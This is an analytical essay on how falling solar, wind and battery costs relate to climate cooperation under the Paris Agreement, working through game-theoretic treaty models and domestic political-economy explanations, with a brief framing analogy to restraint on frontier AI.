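# Falling solar, wind and battery costs: whether cheaper substitutes eased climate cooperation, and whether AI restraint must wait for the same

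## What became cheap after 2010 and what the Paris Agreement asks of states

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, the main cause of global warming. States have negotiated over how to limit it since the early 1990s, and in December 2015 they adopted the Paris Agreement, under which nearly every state has set its own climate pledge. Over roughly the same years, solar power, wind power and batteries went from expensive to cheap. People disagree about how these developments are connected. Some think cheap clean energy made it easier for states to cooperate. Others think states built clean energy for their own reasons and would have done so without a treaty. Still others think public policy and cooperation made clean energy cheap in the first place. A similar question arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If states give up coal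 only once something cheaper can replace it, perhaps they will restrain AI only once a safe alternative is cheap too.

A substitute is a technology that supplies the same service as the harmful one, as solar power supplies electricity in place of coal. The cheaper the substitute, the less a state gives up by limiting the harmful activity. A country that cancels a coal plant and builds nothing in its place loses the electricity. If it builds a solar farm instead, it loses only the difference in cost, and if the solar farm is cheaper than the coal plant, it saves money.

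### The cost record

Comparing a coal plant with a solar farm needs a common measure, because the first burns fuel for decades and the second costs very little to run once it stands. Analysts mostly use the levelised cost of electricity (LCOE), a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output, usually in dollars per megawatt hour (MWh). They discount both halves of the fraction, so that money and electricity count for less the further off they lie:

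LCOE = Σ [cost in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t] ÷ Σ [output in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t]

Here r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and owners demand. If a plant has no fuel bill, the cost of its electricity depends almost entirely on r, the building cost and how much sun or wind the site gets.

The most widely used figures come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewable energy and keeps a database of individual projects. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025*, give these world averages, in 2025 dollars:

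| Technology | 2010 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, LCOE per MWh | $408 | $44 | 89% |
| Onshore wind, LCOE per MWh | $114 | $33 | 71% |
| Offshore wind, LCOE per MWh | about $210 | $78 | 63% |
| Four-hour grid batteries, installed cost per kWh of storage | $2,634 | $140 | 95% |

The battery row shows a construction cost rather than an LCOE, so it can't be compared directly with the other rows. (A four-hour battery can run at full power for four hours before it is empty.) More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 undercut the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. IRENA has an interest in good news about renewables, but *24/7 Renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) quotes a similar estimate from BloombergNEF, a commercial research firm, which puts both solar and onshore wind at around $40.

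Building a large solar farm cost $5,399 per kilowatt in 2010, $2,192 in 2015 and $667 in 2025. The cost had already fallen by about 60% when diplomats finished the Paris Agreement, and it fell by another 70% in the next ten years, which complicates any simple account of how falling costs and the agreement are related.

China weighs heavily in all of these averages because it installed well over half of the world's new solar capacity in 2025 and about three-quarters of the new wind capacity. Dardour and colleagues calculate that without China, the average LCOE is $55 for solar and $51 for onshore wind. Solar power costs $65 in Germany and $35 in India.

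Analysts summarise such declines with a learning rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time its cumulative production doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a cost of $100 falls to $80 after one doubling and to about $33 after five, when cumulative production is 32 times its starting level. The decline depends on the number of doublings rather than the number of years, and a technology that starts tiny can double its production every year or two, which an industry the size of coal power cannot.

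Dardour and colleagues estimate that the global learning rate for the cost of building a plant is about 34% for solar and 25% for onshore wind. World onshore wind capacity grew 6.7-fold between 2010 and 2025, or about 2.7 doublings. At 25% per doubling, the cost should have fallen by 55%; it actually fell by 59%. A close match is expected, because the estimate is based on much the same history.

A learning rate, though, describes a pattern in past data and doesn't show what caused it. Producing more panels makes them cheaper, but cheaper panels also lead people to buy more, a feedback that IRENA's own model includes. Regional estimates for solar range from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe, which would be odd if the learning rate measured a property of the technology itself. More likely, some countries import panels whose costs fell in factories elsewhere. Why production in those factories became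 so cheap is disputed, with public policy a leading explanation.

The rapid fall in solar and wind costs may be over. Between 2024 and 2025, the average LCOE did not change for solar and fell by only 4% for onshore wind. Solar module prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024 because Chinese manufacturers built more factories than the market needed and sold at close to the cost of production, and that kind of saving is hard to repeat. Dardour and colleagues expect the cost of building a solar farm to fall by a little under half by 2035 and the cost of building an onshore wind farm by about a fifth, compared with falls of 88% and 59% since 2010. Batteries are still getting cheaper fast. The cost of four-hour systems fell by close to 30% in 2025 alone, and they now cost less than $70 per kWh in China, although a rise in metal prices in early 2026 may slow the decline for a while.

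### What the LCOE leaves out

LCOE counts costs only up to the plant gate, so it excludes the lines that carry the power away and the storage and back-up needed on windless nights. It also treats a megawatt hour at noon as equal in value to one at dusk. This becomes less accurate as solar spreads, because all the panels in a region produce at the same time and push down the midday price. In Germany, according to Dardour and colleagues, solar farms now earn only about half the average market price for each megawatt hour they sell.

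A project's LCOE does include the cost of financing, through r, but a world average is a bad guide to r in a poor country. Dardour and colleagues put the real cost of capital for a standard renewable project at around 3% in the United States and Australia and above 10% in the riskiest economies. By a rough calculation, if solar panels cost the 2025 average of $667 per kilowatt to build and run at 16% of capacity for 25 years, the building cost alone comes to about $27 per MWh at a 3% cost of capital and about $52 at 10%. Expensive capital raises the cost of coal and gas power less, because much of that cost is fuel, which the owner buys as the plant burns it. The world averages therefore understate the cost of restraint in many of the developing countries where most new demand for electricity will arise.

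Dardour and colleagues included the missing storage in what they call a firm LCOE. They took the hourly output of a solar project over one representative weather year, added batteries and extra panels until the combination could meet 95% of a constant demand, and counted the total cost. For a hypothetical 100-megawatt plant in Las Vegas, the ordinary LCOE is $43. Reaching 95% takes 592 MWh of batteries and 62 megawatts of extra panels, which brings the firm LCOE to $113. It would be far higher with batteries alone, because beyond about 86% each further point of reliability requires more batteries that sit idle except during a rare run of dark days.

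Round-the-clock solar is expensive in Las Vegas, mostly because building and financing cost more in the United States. At good sites in several other countries, it cost about $54 to $82 per MWh in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020. Electricity from new coal plants in China costs $70 to $85 per MWh, and electricity from new gas plants there generally costs more than $100. China also has the cheapest firm solar, with a lowest modelled cost of $34 per MWh at 95% reliability in a sample of 252 projects.

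Some of these comparisons favor solar more than they appear to. The $70 to $85 is for coal plants not yet built, and Dardour and colleagues note in a footnote that the usual benchmark for Chinese coal power is $50 to $65. The gas figures are even less reliable. *24/7 Renewables* puts the cost of new American gas power at $102, but two months later Dardour and colleagues gave about $53 for the United States and used $102 as a world average. If the lower number is right, firm solar in Las Vegas costs about twice as much as new gas power. At 95% reliability, another source also has to supply the remaining 5%.

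The firm LCOE can also overstate costs. No power grid needs every plant to run around the clock, because other plants, transmission lines and flexible customers help balance supply and demand, so the firm LCOE is closer to an upper bound than to a typical cost. On balance, the figures support a fairly strong claim about new plants in sunny places with affordable credit. They are weaker evidence about closing an existing coal plant, because the replacement must then cost less than the coal plant's running cost alone. Dardour and colleagues do, however, cite a BloombergNEF analysis in which wind farms with storage meet that test in China, Germany and the United Kingdom.

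### Why states might want a treaty at all

If clean energy were cheaper everywhere and for every purpose, states would need no treaty to adopt it. Where restraint still costs something, the country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and a cut in one country benefits all of them. A country can do better by free-riding, which means benefiting from other states' restraint without restraining itself.

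Suppose ten equal states can each cut emissions at a cost of 3, and each cut brings benefits of 10, split equally so that every state gets 1. If everyone cuts, each state receives 10 and pays 3, for a net gain of 7. But a state that sits out while the other nine cut receives 9 and pays nothing. Sitting out is better by 2 whatever the others do, and if every state reasons this way, they all end up with 0. This is why people usually describe climate change as a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party produce a result none of them wants.

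Now let a substitute bring the cost of the cut down from 3 to 0.5. Each state gains by cutting even if nobody else does, and there is nothing left for a treaty to solve. At a cost of 1.5 the temptation to free-ride survives, but it has shrunk from 2 to 0.5, and a fairly weak agreement might be enough to overcome it. So a cheaper substitute can make cooperation easier or make it unnecessary, depending on how far the cost falls. A good deal of the argument about the years since 2010 is over which of these happened. (Real states are not equal, of course. A very large one keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts, and any state that burns less coal gets cleaner air whatever its neighbours do.)

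### How the Paris Agreement works

The Paris Agreement belongs to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of 1992. Its parties aim to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5 °C. Under Article 4 of UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each state prepares a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate pledge that it writes itself and renews every five years. The parties did not divide the work among themselves, and no state needs another's approval for its pledge. Each new NDC is to go beyond the last one and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", which leaves governments a lot of room to judge their own pledges.

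The strictest duties are procedural. Every state must submit an NDC and regularly report its emissions and the information that others need to follow its progress. Experts then review the reports. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties hold a global stocktake to compare their collective progress with the shared aim before they write the next round of pledges. They knew from the start that the pledges were too weak. In the decision that adopted the treaty, part of UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), they noted that the first round pointed to emissions of 55 gigatonnes in 2030, while staying below 2 °C required 40.

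The duty to fulfil the pledge itself is weaker. States must pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" what they promised. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, classes the duties on cutting emissions as binding obligations of conduct, so a state must make an effort but does not break the treaty merely by falling short.

Falling short carries no penalty either. Article 15 sets up a committee of experts to promote compliance and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Judging by the UNFCCC's *PAICC 15 Meeting Report*, the secretariat mostly informs this committee about which states have submitted their NDCs and mandatory reports. Ibrahim, Maljean-Dubois and Owley (2021), in *The Paris Agreement Compliance Mechanism*, point out that the treaty has no international tribunal or trade sanctions behind it, so its success depends on whether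 countries follow the reporting rules. A state can also leave by giving notice once it has been a party for three years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union. UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol* puts the average target at 5% below 1990 emissions over 2008 to 2012. A state that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30% of that amount, and UNFCCC rules barred it from selling emission permits until it was back in good standing.

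### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Because states now set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, a stronger target doesn't necessarily show that a government has decided to do more. When solar prices fall, a government may pledge deeper emissions cuts because it can now afford them, or it may simply write down what its power companies were going to build anyway.

Whether falling costs changed emissions is a separate question from whether they changed what states promised. A state can build much less than it promises, or build a great deal that its nationally determined contribution (NDC) never mentions. It can also build solar farms and coal plants side by side, in which case cheap clean power adds to the electricity supply without cutting emissions much.

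Causation may also run the other way. Manufacturers learn to make solar panels more cheaply as cumulative production grows, and every panel that a government subsidised for the sake of the climate added to that production. If enough of those subsidies resulted from cooperation between states, then cooperation helped cause the fall in costs that later seemed to make cooperation easy.

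## The view that cheaper substitutes make cooperation easier

The Copenhagen conference of 2009 was the last big attempt at a climate agreement before Paris, and most observers thought it failed. Six years later, nearly every state adopted the Paris Agreement. By then the cost of building a solar farm had fallen by about 60%, and several researchers concluded that cheaper clean energy was a large part of the reason for the different outcome.

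### The claim about Paris

Mark Cooper, an energy analyst at Vermont Law School, argued in 2016 that technological progress over the previous quarter-century had made the agreement possible by letting governments cut emissions without giving up economic development for billions of people. He used three published plans for a low-carbon economy and three sets of price projections to compare the power sources a planner would choose on environmental grounds with those chosen on cost. The two lists were almost identical. The cheapest route to low-carbon electricity relied entirely on renewables and would probably cost less than continuing with fossil fuels and nuclear power.

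If that is right, a poor country in 2015 didn't have to choose between growth and protecting the climate. But Cooper's calculation shows only that a deal made economic sense if the projections were sound, and one set of prices came from the same researchers as one of the plans. The calculation doesn't show that delegates believed such projections, or that they would have failed to reach a deal if solar power had stayed expensive.

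Schmidt and Sewerin (2017), in *Technology as a driver of climate and energy politics*, describe how falling costs could have changed the negotiations. While clean energy was expensive, climate talks were about sharing a burden, and each delegation had a reason to seek the smallest target it could. As the technologies became competitive, governments began to see them as a source of local industry and jobs, so they had less reason to haggle over national targets and more reason to adopt ambitious policies at home. This suits an agreement in which states write their own pledges. Schmidt and Sewerin accept that French diplomacy and the lessons of Copenhagen mattered too, but they call innovation an "additional decisive factor".

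They stress that the fall in costs came as a surprise. A well-known 2007 report by the consultancy McKinsey greatly overestimated the future cost of renewables and left out electric cars. In a shorter article, *Technological innovation 'trumps' politics* (2017), Schmidt spells out the contrast with Copenhagen in 2009, when many low-carbon technologies were expensive and analysts expected their costs to fall slowly. The surprise helps the argument, since delegates who had foreseen the fall could have acted on it in 2009. In *Keeping up with the renewable revolution* (2018), the research institute Climate Analytics similarly argued that governments now had room to promise more, because they had based their first pledges on cost information from before 2014.

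The evidence for this view is thin. Schmidt and Sewerin themselves write that systematic empirical work on how innovation changes politics is "largely lacking". Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, counts only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, and considers that too few to learn much from. Other things besides costs also changed between 2009 and 2015. Schmidt notes that many analysts credit Paris's success to its voluntary pledges. A state that sets its own target gives up little by joining, whatever solar panels cost, and Harstad reviews models in which shallow agreements attract more members for much the same reason. The Paris Agreement's large membership is therefore weak evidence that cheap technology made states more cooperative.

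Talk of opportunities is also ambiguous. A government that wants solar factories for the jobs will build them with or without a treaty. If that describes most governments, falling costs made cooperation unnecessary more than they eased it. Adding a treaty to the earlier example of ten states helps separate these two effects.

### A treaty among ten states

As before, each state either abates (cuts its emissions) or doesn't, and each cut brings every state a benefit of 1. Let c be the cost of a cut to the state that makes it. If c is below 10, the group does best when every state abates, but without an agreement a state abates only if c is below 1.

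Economists usually model the treaty in two steps. Each state decides whether to join, and then the members jointly do what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A self-enforcing agreement holds without a world authority because no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). These two conditions are still the standard test in recent work such as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). The ten-state model is a small version of one that Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, take from an earlier book by the economist Scott Barrett.

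If c is 7.5, each member of a treaty with n members gains n − 7.5 when they all abate. With seven members, each would lose 0.5, so they don't abate. With eight, each gains 0.5, so they do. If one of the eight left, the other seven would stop abating and it would get 0 instead of 0.5, so it prefers to stay. An outsider already gets 8 without abating and would get only 9 − 7.5 = 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. Eight is therefore the only size at which the members abate and no state wants to leave or join. The eight members gain 0.5 each and the two outsiders gain 8 each, for a total of 20. If all ten states abated, they would gain 2.5 each, for a total of 25.

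If a substitute lowers c to 2.5, each member of a treaty of eight gains 5.5, much more than before, but members now have an incentive to leave. If one does, the other seven still gain 4.5 each by abating, so they continue, and the state that left gains 7 without abating. Members keep leaving for the same reason until three remain. If one of those three left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by abating, so they would stop. The three members therefore stay and gain 0.5 each, while the seven outsiders gain 3 each. Total gains are 22.5, compared with 75 under full cooperation.

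When c falls to 0.9, a state that abates gets back more than it pays, even if it acts alone. All ten states therefore abate without a treaty, and each gains 9.1, for a total of 91.

| Cost of abating (c) | States that abate | Total gains | Gains if all ten abate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 17.8 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 10, with no treaty | 91 | 91 |

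Karp and Simon give the general rule when the cost c is above 1. Membership is c rounded up to the next whole number, and total gains are membership times (10 − c). As c falls from 7.5 to 1.1, the number of states that abate drops from eight to two, and total gains end up slightly lower even though each cut is far cheaper.

When restraint is expensive, abating is worthwhile only for a large group, and every member knows that the treaty would collapse if it left. As the cost falls, a smaller group will keep abating on its own, so the other states can leave without ending the treaty. The temptation to free-ride, c − 1, shrinks as c falls, but a state also considers what the others would do if it left. Once c is below 1, abating is worthwhile even for a single state, and no state gains by free-riding.

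Barrett (2010), in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, found the same pattern with 100 states and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. At a cost of 79.5 per unit, 80 states sign a treaty to run the machines. At a cost of 19.5, only 20 sign, the amount removed falls by three-quarters, and total gains fall from 16,400 to 16,100. A lower cost does help, though, with a combined treaty whose members must both run the machines and make ordinary emission cuts. This treaty can't be sustained at the higher cost, but at the lower cost it can be sustained with 20 members, and total gains are more than twice what two separate treaties would bring.

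These membership figures can't be read as forecasts, because real states differ in size and in how much climate change harms them, and ministers don't usually calculate whether their country is the eighth or ninth member. Karp and Simon do report that laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction that, in the simplest version of the game, few players join. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* describes earlier work in which differences between countries make large treaties stable, but only if the treaties include countries that contribute little.

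### The same states over many years

The treaty model gives each state one decision about joining. In practice governments deal with each other for decades, and a state that breaks its word today can expect others to remember. Suppose the ten states face the same choice in every period, and that all of them abate as long as everyone has abated so far. If any state ever defects, all of them stop for good. (Game theorists call this a trigger strategy.)

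How well this works depends on how much states care about the future. The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff compared with this period's, so with δ = 0.9 a gain of 10 next period is worth 9 now. A state that keeps cooperating gets 10 − c in every period, which is worth (10 − c) ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A state that defects gets 9 once, from the other nine states' cuts, and then nothing. Cooperation therefore holds if

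(10 − c) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 9, which rearranges to δ ≥ (c − 1) ÷ 9.

Full cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.72 when c = 7.5, but only 0.17 when c = 2.5. Cheaper restraint lowers the threshold because a defector saves less (1.5 instead of 6.5) and loses more in each later period (7.5 instead of 2.5).

A period lasts as long as other states take to notice a defection and respond. If that takes five years, roughly the interval between global stocktakes under the Paris Agreement, a minimum discount factor of 0.72 means that states can discount the future by at most about 7% a year. A minimum of 0.17 would let them discount it by more than 40% a year, a condition that even quite short-sighted governments should meet.

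Since the payoffs are identical in the two models, the opposite answers must come from what the other states do after one drops out. In the treaty model they keep abating if they still benefit from it, while in the repeated game they stop forever, even if stopping hurts them. At c = 2.5, the nine others could each gain 6.5 per period by continuing without the defector, but they give this up to punish it. Under the trigger strategy, cooperation therefore depends on every state at c = 2.5, just as it does at c = 7.5.

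A potential defector might not believe such a threat. Nine governments losing 6.5 each would sooner or later meet and agree to start again, and a defector that expects this has little to fear. At c = 7.5 they would lose only 1.5 each, so the threat is easier to believe. Lowering the cost of restraint therefore makes defection less tempting, but it also increases what the other governments lose by punishing it.

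Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, show that a milder punishment can get around this problem. They prove that if the discount factor δ is high enough, an efficient agreement among all states can survive the temptation to skip the punishment and resume cooperating. In the ten-state model, such a punishment requires the defector to abate in the next period while a few other states take that period off, after which everyone abates again. At c = 2.5, two states can take the period off. Each gets 8 instead of 7.5, so neither wants to call off the punishment. If three took it off, each would get only 7, and everyone would rather skip the punishment. The defector gains 1.5 by cheating and loses 2 one period later, so it has no reason to cheat if δ is at least 0.75. At c = 7.5, seven states can take the period off, and δ must be at least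 0.93.

Cheaper substitutes still make cooperation easier under the more believable threat, but the effect is much smaller than the drop from 0.72 to 0.17. It is also not steady, since at c = 1.9 only one state can credibly take the period off and the required discount factor goes back up to 0.9.

Barrett also points out that if states can make slightly stronger threats than the treaty model allows, membership can rise to full participation, but each member must then cut less for the agreement to hold. Kerr, Lippert and Lou observe that thirty years of climate negotiations have not borne out the more hopeful results about repeated play. The Paris Agreement also contains nothing like a trigger strategy. It has no article under which states cut less because another state broke its pledge, and its compliance committee may not punish anyone. States could still retaliate informally, and some scholars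 of international law think concern for reputation is the main reason states keep to their treaties. Cheap substitutes can therefore still help cooperation, but probably less than the formula implies.

### When states choose how much to cut

In the model so far, each of the ten states either abates or does not, at a constant cost. Real governments choose how deeply to cut, and the first cuts are usually the cheapest. Barrett works through a version in which each further cut costs more than the last, with marginal cost rising linearly. The self-enforcing treaty then has three members, whether abatement is cheap or expensive.

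If ten states each cut emissions by 1 unit on their own, the total is 10. With a treaty, three members cut 3 units each and the other seven states still cut 1 each, for a total of 16. Full cooperation would bring 100. If a new technology halves the cost of cutting emissions at every level, the three totals double to 20, 32 and 200. Every state cuts more and the planet is better off, but the treaty still closes only one-fifteenth of the gap between acting alone and full cooperation.

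Karp and Simon show that the three-member limit holds fairly generally as long as benefits rise in proportion to total cuts, every state has some reason to cut alone, and the marginal cost of cutting never rises more slowly as cuts get deeper. If marginal cost levels off instead, a stable treaty can have any number of members. They think this case is more realistic, because a country normally has several technologies to choose from, and the marginal cost across all of them is seldom so regular. A country might use up its cheap efficiency measures, face steeply rising costs for a while, and then be able to replace one coal plant after another with solar farms at about the same cost each.

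A state that joins such a treaty loses something by raising its own cuts to the members' level, but it gains because all the members cut more once the treaty is larger. A substitute that lowers the cost of deep cuts, of the kind only a large treaty would attempt, increases this gain without changing the loss, so more states want to join. A substitute that mainly lowers the cost of cuts a smaller treaty was already making may not have this effect. Whether cheap solar power enlarges a treaty therefore depends partly on which cuts it makes cheaper, and that can't be inferred from an average fall in LCOE.

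### Technologies that get better as more states adopt them

The case for cheap substitutes is stronger if each state's cost of switching falls as others switch. In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett asked whether a treaty that funds research into a new technology and then spreads it can do better than one that limits emissions. He concluded that in general it can't, because states free-ride on adopting the technology just as they free-ride on cutting emissions. The exception is a technology with increasing returns, which becomes more worthwhile for each user as others adopt it.

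A small change to the ten-state model shows why. Suppose the states are considering switching their ships to a clean fuel. Each switch still brings every state a benefit of 1, but the cost is 4 for a state that switches alone and falls by 0.4 for every other state that has switched, since more ports then stock the fuel and more yards build the engines. A state that goes first pays 4 and gets 1. Once eight states have switched, the cost to a ninth is only 0.8, so it gains by switching whether or not it cares about the others. There are two stable outcomes, one in which nobody switches and one in which all ten do and each gains 9.6. In the second, a state that went back to the old fuel would save 0.4 and lose 1, so the others don't need to threaten it to keep it from leaving.

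The remaining problem is coordination. Each state wants to switch if enough others do, but first wants to be sure that they will. A treaty that takes effect only once eight states ratify it would solve this, because signing would carry no risk and the last two states would then follow of their own accord.

In *Getting to Zero*, Barrett (2022) develops the argument with a tipping point, the number of states that must switch before the rest find it worthwhile to follow. Research can be valuable even if it doesn't make the technology cheap enough for one state to adopt alone. In the shipping example, research that lowers the first state's cost from 4 to 2.8 moves the tipping point from eight states to five. If no single state finds the research worth funding, states need to cooperate on it so that they can later switch with little cooperation. Barrett suggests trying this with green fuels for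 aviation and shipping, and new processes for aluminium and steel.

Narita and Wagner, in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, found that the more a state's cost depends on what other states do, the less certain it can be that switching will pay off, which makes widespread switching harder to achieve. In their model, which accounts for the expense of switching quickly, expectations alone can determine whether states adopt some technologies. A treaty then has to give governments confidence that others will switch, and a low price today may not be enough.

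Solar panels fit the argument less well than ships. A country can connect them to its own grid whatever its neighbours do, and the price reductions from past production don't vanish if others stop buying. Panels do get cheaper for everyone as more states install them and producers learn, which is a kind of increasing return. But this also gives each state a reason to wait while others pay for the expensive early years. The coordination argument is more convincing for charging networks and shipping fuels, where users depend on others making the same choice, than for solar panels, whose cost fell the most.

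### Treaties that pay for research

Hoel and de Zeeuw's *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (2009) disputed Barrett's negative answer without relying on increasing returns. Barrett had assumed that the cost of adopting the new technology was fixed once a certain amount of research was complete. In Hoel and de Zeeuw's model, each extra unit of research lowers the adoption cost further, and states form the treaty before deciding how much research to fund.

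In their example there are 20 countries, and each adoption brings every country a benefit of 1. The cost of adopting is 225 divided by total research spending. When spending reaches 225, the cost falls to 1 and every country is willing to adopt without a treaty. Without cooperation, each country may pay 11.25 for research, knowing that the plan fails if it doesn't, and end up with a net gain of 7.75. This wastes money, because the 20 countries acting together would spend only 67 on research, accept a higher adoption cost, and gain 13.29 each.

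A treaty can do better than the uncooperative outcome. Sixteen members together spend 60, which leaves an adoption cost of 3.75, and each member gains 8.5. The four outsiders adopt nothing and gain 16 each. If one member left, the remaining fifteen could get only about 7.25 each by continuing, so they would dissolve the treaty and each go back to paying its own costs. The state that left would then get 7.75, less than the 8.5 it had as a member. If members could not go back to paying their own costs, the stable treaty would have ten members, and the average gain would be 5.26 instead of 10.

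Cheap technology can strengthen a treaty by giving members an acceptable alternative if it fails. If research can bring adoption costs low enough for states to act alone, members have less reason to remain in a shrinking group that others can exploit. But in Hoel and de Zeeuw's game, it is also stable for no country to fund any research, since none wants to start alone. They assume that countries settle on the better outcome, but a member that expected no research after the treaty collapsed would reason quite differently. Their result also concerns research that states have yet to fund, so it offers little evidence about a treaty negotiated after the technology is already cheap.

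### Investment that makes promises credible

Building clean energy also changes what a state will want to do later. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019), in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, study a repeated game in which countries invest in technology and then decide how much to emit. If countries are patient enough, they can reach the ideal outcome without paying special attention to investment. If they aren't, the best agreement requires them to build more green technology than would otherwise be efficient, because a country with plenty of wind and solar power has less to gain from burning coal.

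The ten-state model shows the trade. Leave c at 7.5, where full cooperation under the trigger strategy needs a discount factor of 0.72, and suppose that states are less patient than that. Now let each state spend 4 in advance on equipment that lowers its later cost of abating from 7.5 to 4. The total cost is 8, so every state wastes 0.5 per period. But once it has paid for the equipment, a defector saves only 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 6.5. Each state still gains 2 per period from cooperating, and the required discount factor falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.6. States with a discount factor of 0.65 can then cooperate when they otherwise couldn't. (A state that refuses to buy the equipment gains nothing, because the others see this before they abate.)

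Harstad and colleagues find that compliance is harder to secure when green investment is expensive, which is probably the best theoretical support for the view that cheap substitutes ease cooperation. Cheaper solar farms let a country bind itself to its promises for less money. Harstad and colleagues also conclude that the most reluctant countries, such as those that suffer least from climate change, should invest the most in green technology, because they are the most tempted to break their promises. Negotiators usually offer reluctant countries easier terms instead, which may help bring them into a treaty but does little to make them comply afterwards.

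Harstad's 2024 survey describes a disadvantage of investing early. When states bargain over emission limits, a country that has already built a lot of renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter limit. Governments that expect this invest less before the talks, and a series of short-term agreements can leave everyone worse off than no agreement. The problem should be smaller under the Paris Agreement because states write their own pledges, although other governments can still press a country that could obviously do more.

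Very cheap green technology brings back the problem of punishing countries that cheat. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2020), in *Policies and Instruments for Self-Enforcing Treaties*, allow countries to vary their emissions continuously and find that the advice to overinvest holds only while green technology is expensive. When it is cheap and cutting energy use is costly, the best agreement may have to limit green investment and penalise countries that build too much clean energy. This is because a country that runs almost entirely on solar and wind power would not want to go back to coal to punish another country, and other countries, knowing this, have less reason to fear punishment if they cheat.

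It is hard to imagine a government proposing such a rule. The result also depends on states agreeing to fixed quantities of emissions and investment. If they agree on carbon taxes and investment subsidies instead, the agreement does not need to hold investment back. When one country defects, investors in the others expect cooperation to break down and choose to build less clean energy, which leaves their governments willing to retaliate.

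## The view that states built clean energy for their own reasons

The treaty models assume that a government weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the benefit to the climate, and prefers to leave the cuts to others. Many prominent economists see the problem this way. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* quotes William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, who wrote in 2015 that treaties had largely failed because of "the strong incentives for free-riding". But governments also want factories, cleaner air and smaller fuel bills, and they can get all of these from solar and wind power without a treaty. If those motives explain most of what they built, falling costs influenced each country's decisions separately and had little to do with cooperation.

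### What Aklin and Mildenberger found

The best-known case against the free-riding account is *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, by the political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2020). They argue that if worry about free-riders governs climate policy, two things should follow: governments should do more when others do more and hold back when others hold back, and they should do little until a treaty keeps free-riders in check.

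Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found little support for either expectation. Governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and whether or not a treaty that deals with free-riding is in force. For example, Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before any climate treaty existed. When the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union carried on with it and opened its carbon market in 2005.

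They think distributive conflict explains climate policy better. This is the struggle within a country between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose. A carbon tax, for example, hurts mine owners and steelmakers and helps companies that build wind farms. Policy depends on which side has more influence, so it can change after an election even if nothing has changed abroad.

Aklin and Mildenberger also make a more cautious claim that is harder to dispute, which is that even the subtler versions of the free-riding account are "observationally equivalent" to distributive conflict, meaning that both predict the same behaviour. A government with a weak climate law may be leaving the work to other countries, or it may have lost a fight with its coal industry. Its public statements don't show which, because a minister who gave in to the coal industry can still blame China for not doing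 enough. Weak climate policy, which people often cite as proof of free-riding, is therefore poor evidence for it.

Penalties for countries that stay outside a climate agreement might help if governments are free-riding, but they won't do much when a government wants to act but can't get a law through its own parliament.

### Owners of assets and the fight inside countries

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) independently reached a similar view in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, and also described how the domestic fight changes over time. They distinguish owners of climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields and cattle farms, from owners of climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property and fisheries. They count jobs and skills as assets too, so a coal miner belongs to the first group.

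In their theory, an owner's political power depends on the value of their assets. Valuable assets pay for lobbying, and governments hesitate to harm an important industry even without lobbying. A policy that cuts emissions lowers the value of an oil field, so its owner is less able to resist the next policy. If the owner blocks the policy, warming continues and coastal property loses value instead. Each decision therefore changes who has power in the next round, whereas in the ten-state model the payoffs never change.

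Colgan and colleagues expect these fights to become "existential" because each side could entirely lose something central to it. Their example is Bełchatów, a Polish town of about 60,000 people whose power plants supply a fifth of the country's electricity. The company that runs the mine and the plants directly employs 8,000 of the townspeople. Such a town can't compromise over coal as easily as it might over a tariff.

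Climate policy changes when enough asset owners change sides. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* uses "flipping" for a shift in one owner's holdings from mostly climate-forcing to mostly climate-vulnerable, and "realignment" for a shift in the balance of power within a whole country or industry group. Some carmakers that used to resist climate policies now support them because they hope to profit from electric vehicles.

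In this theory, the oil company's main opponent is someone with a house on the coast, not someone with a solar farm, but the theory extends quite naturally to cheap renewables. Cheaper solar power reduces a coal plant's value even if parliament passes no climate law. Cheap panels also create a new group of manufacturers, installers and panel owners who would lose if the government changed course.

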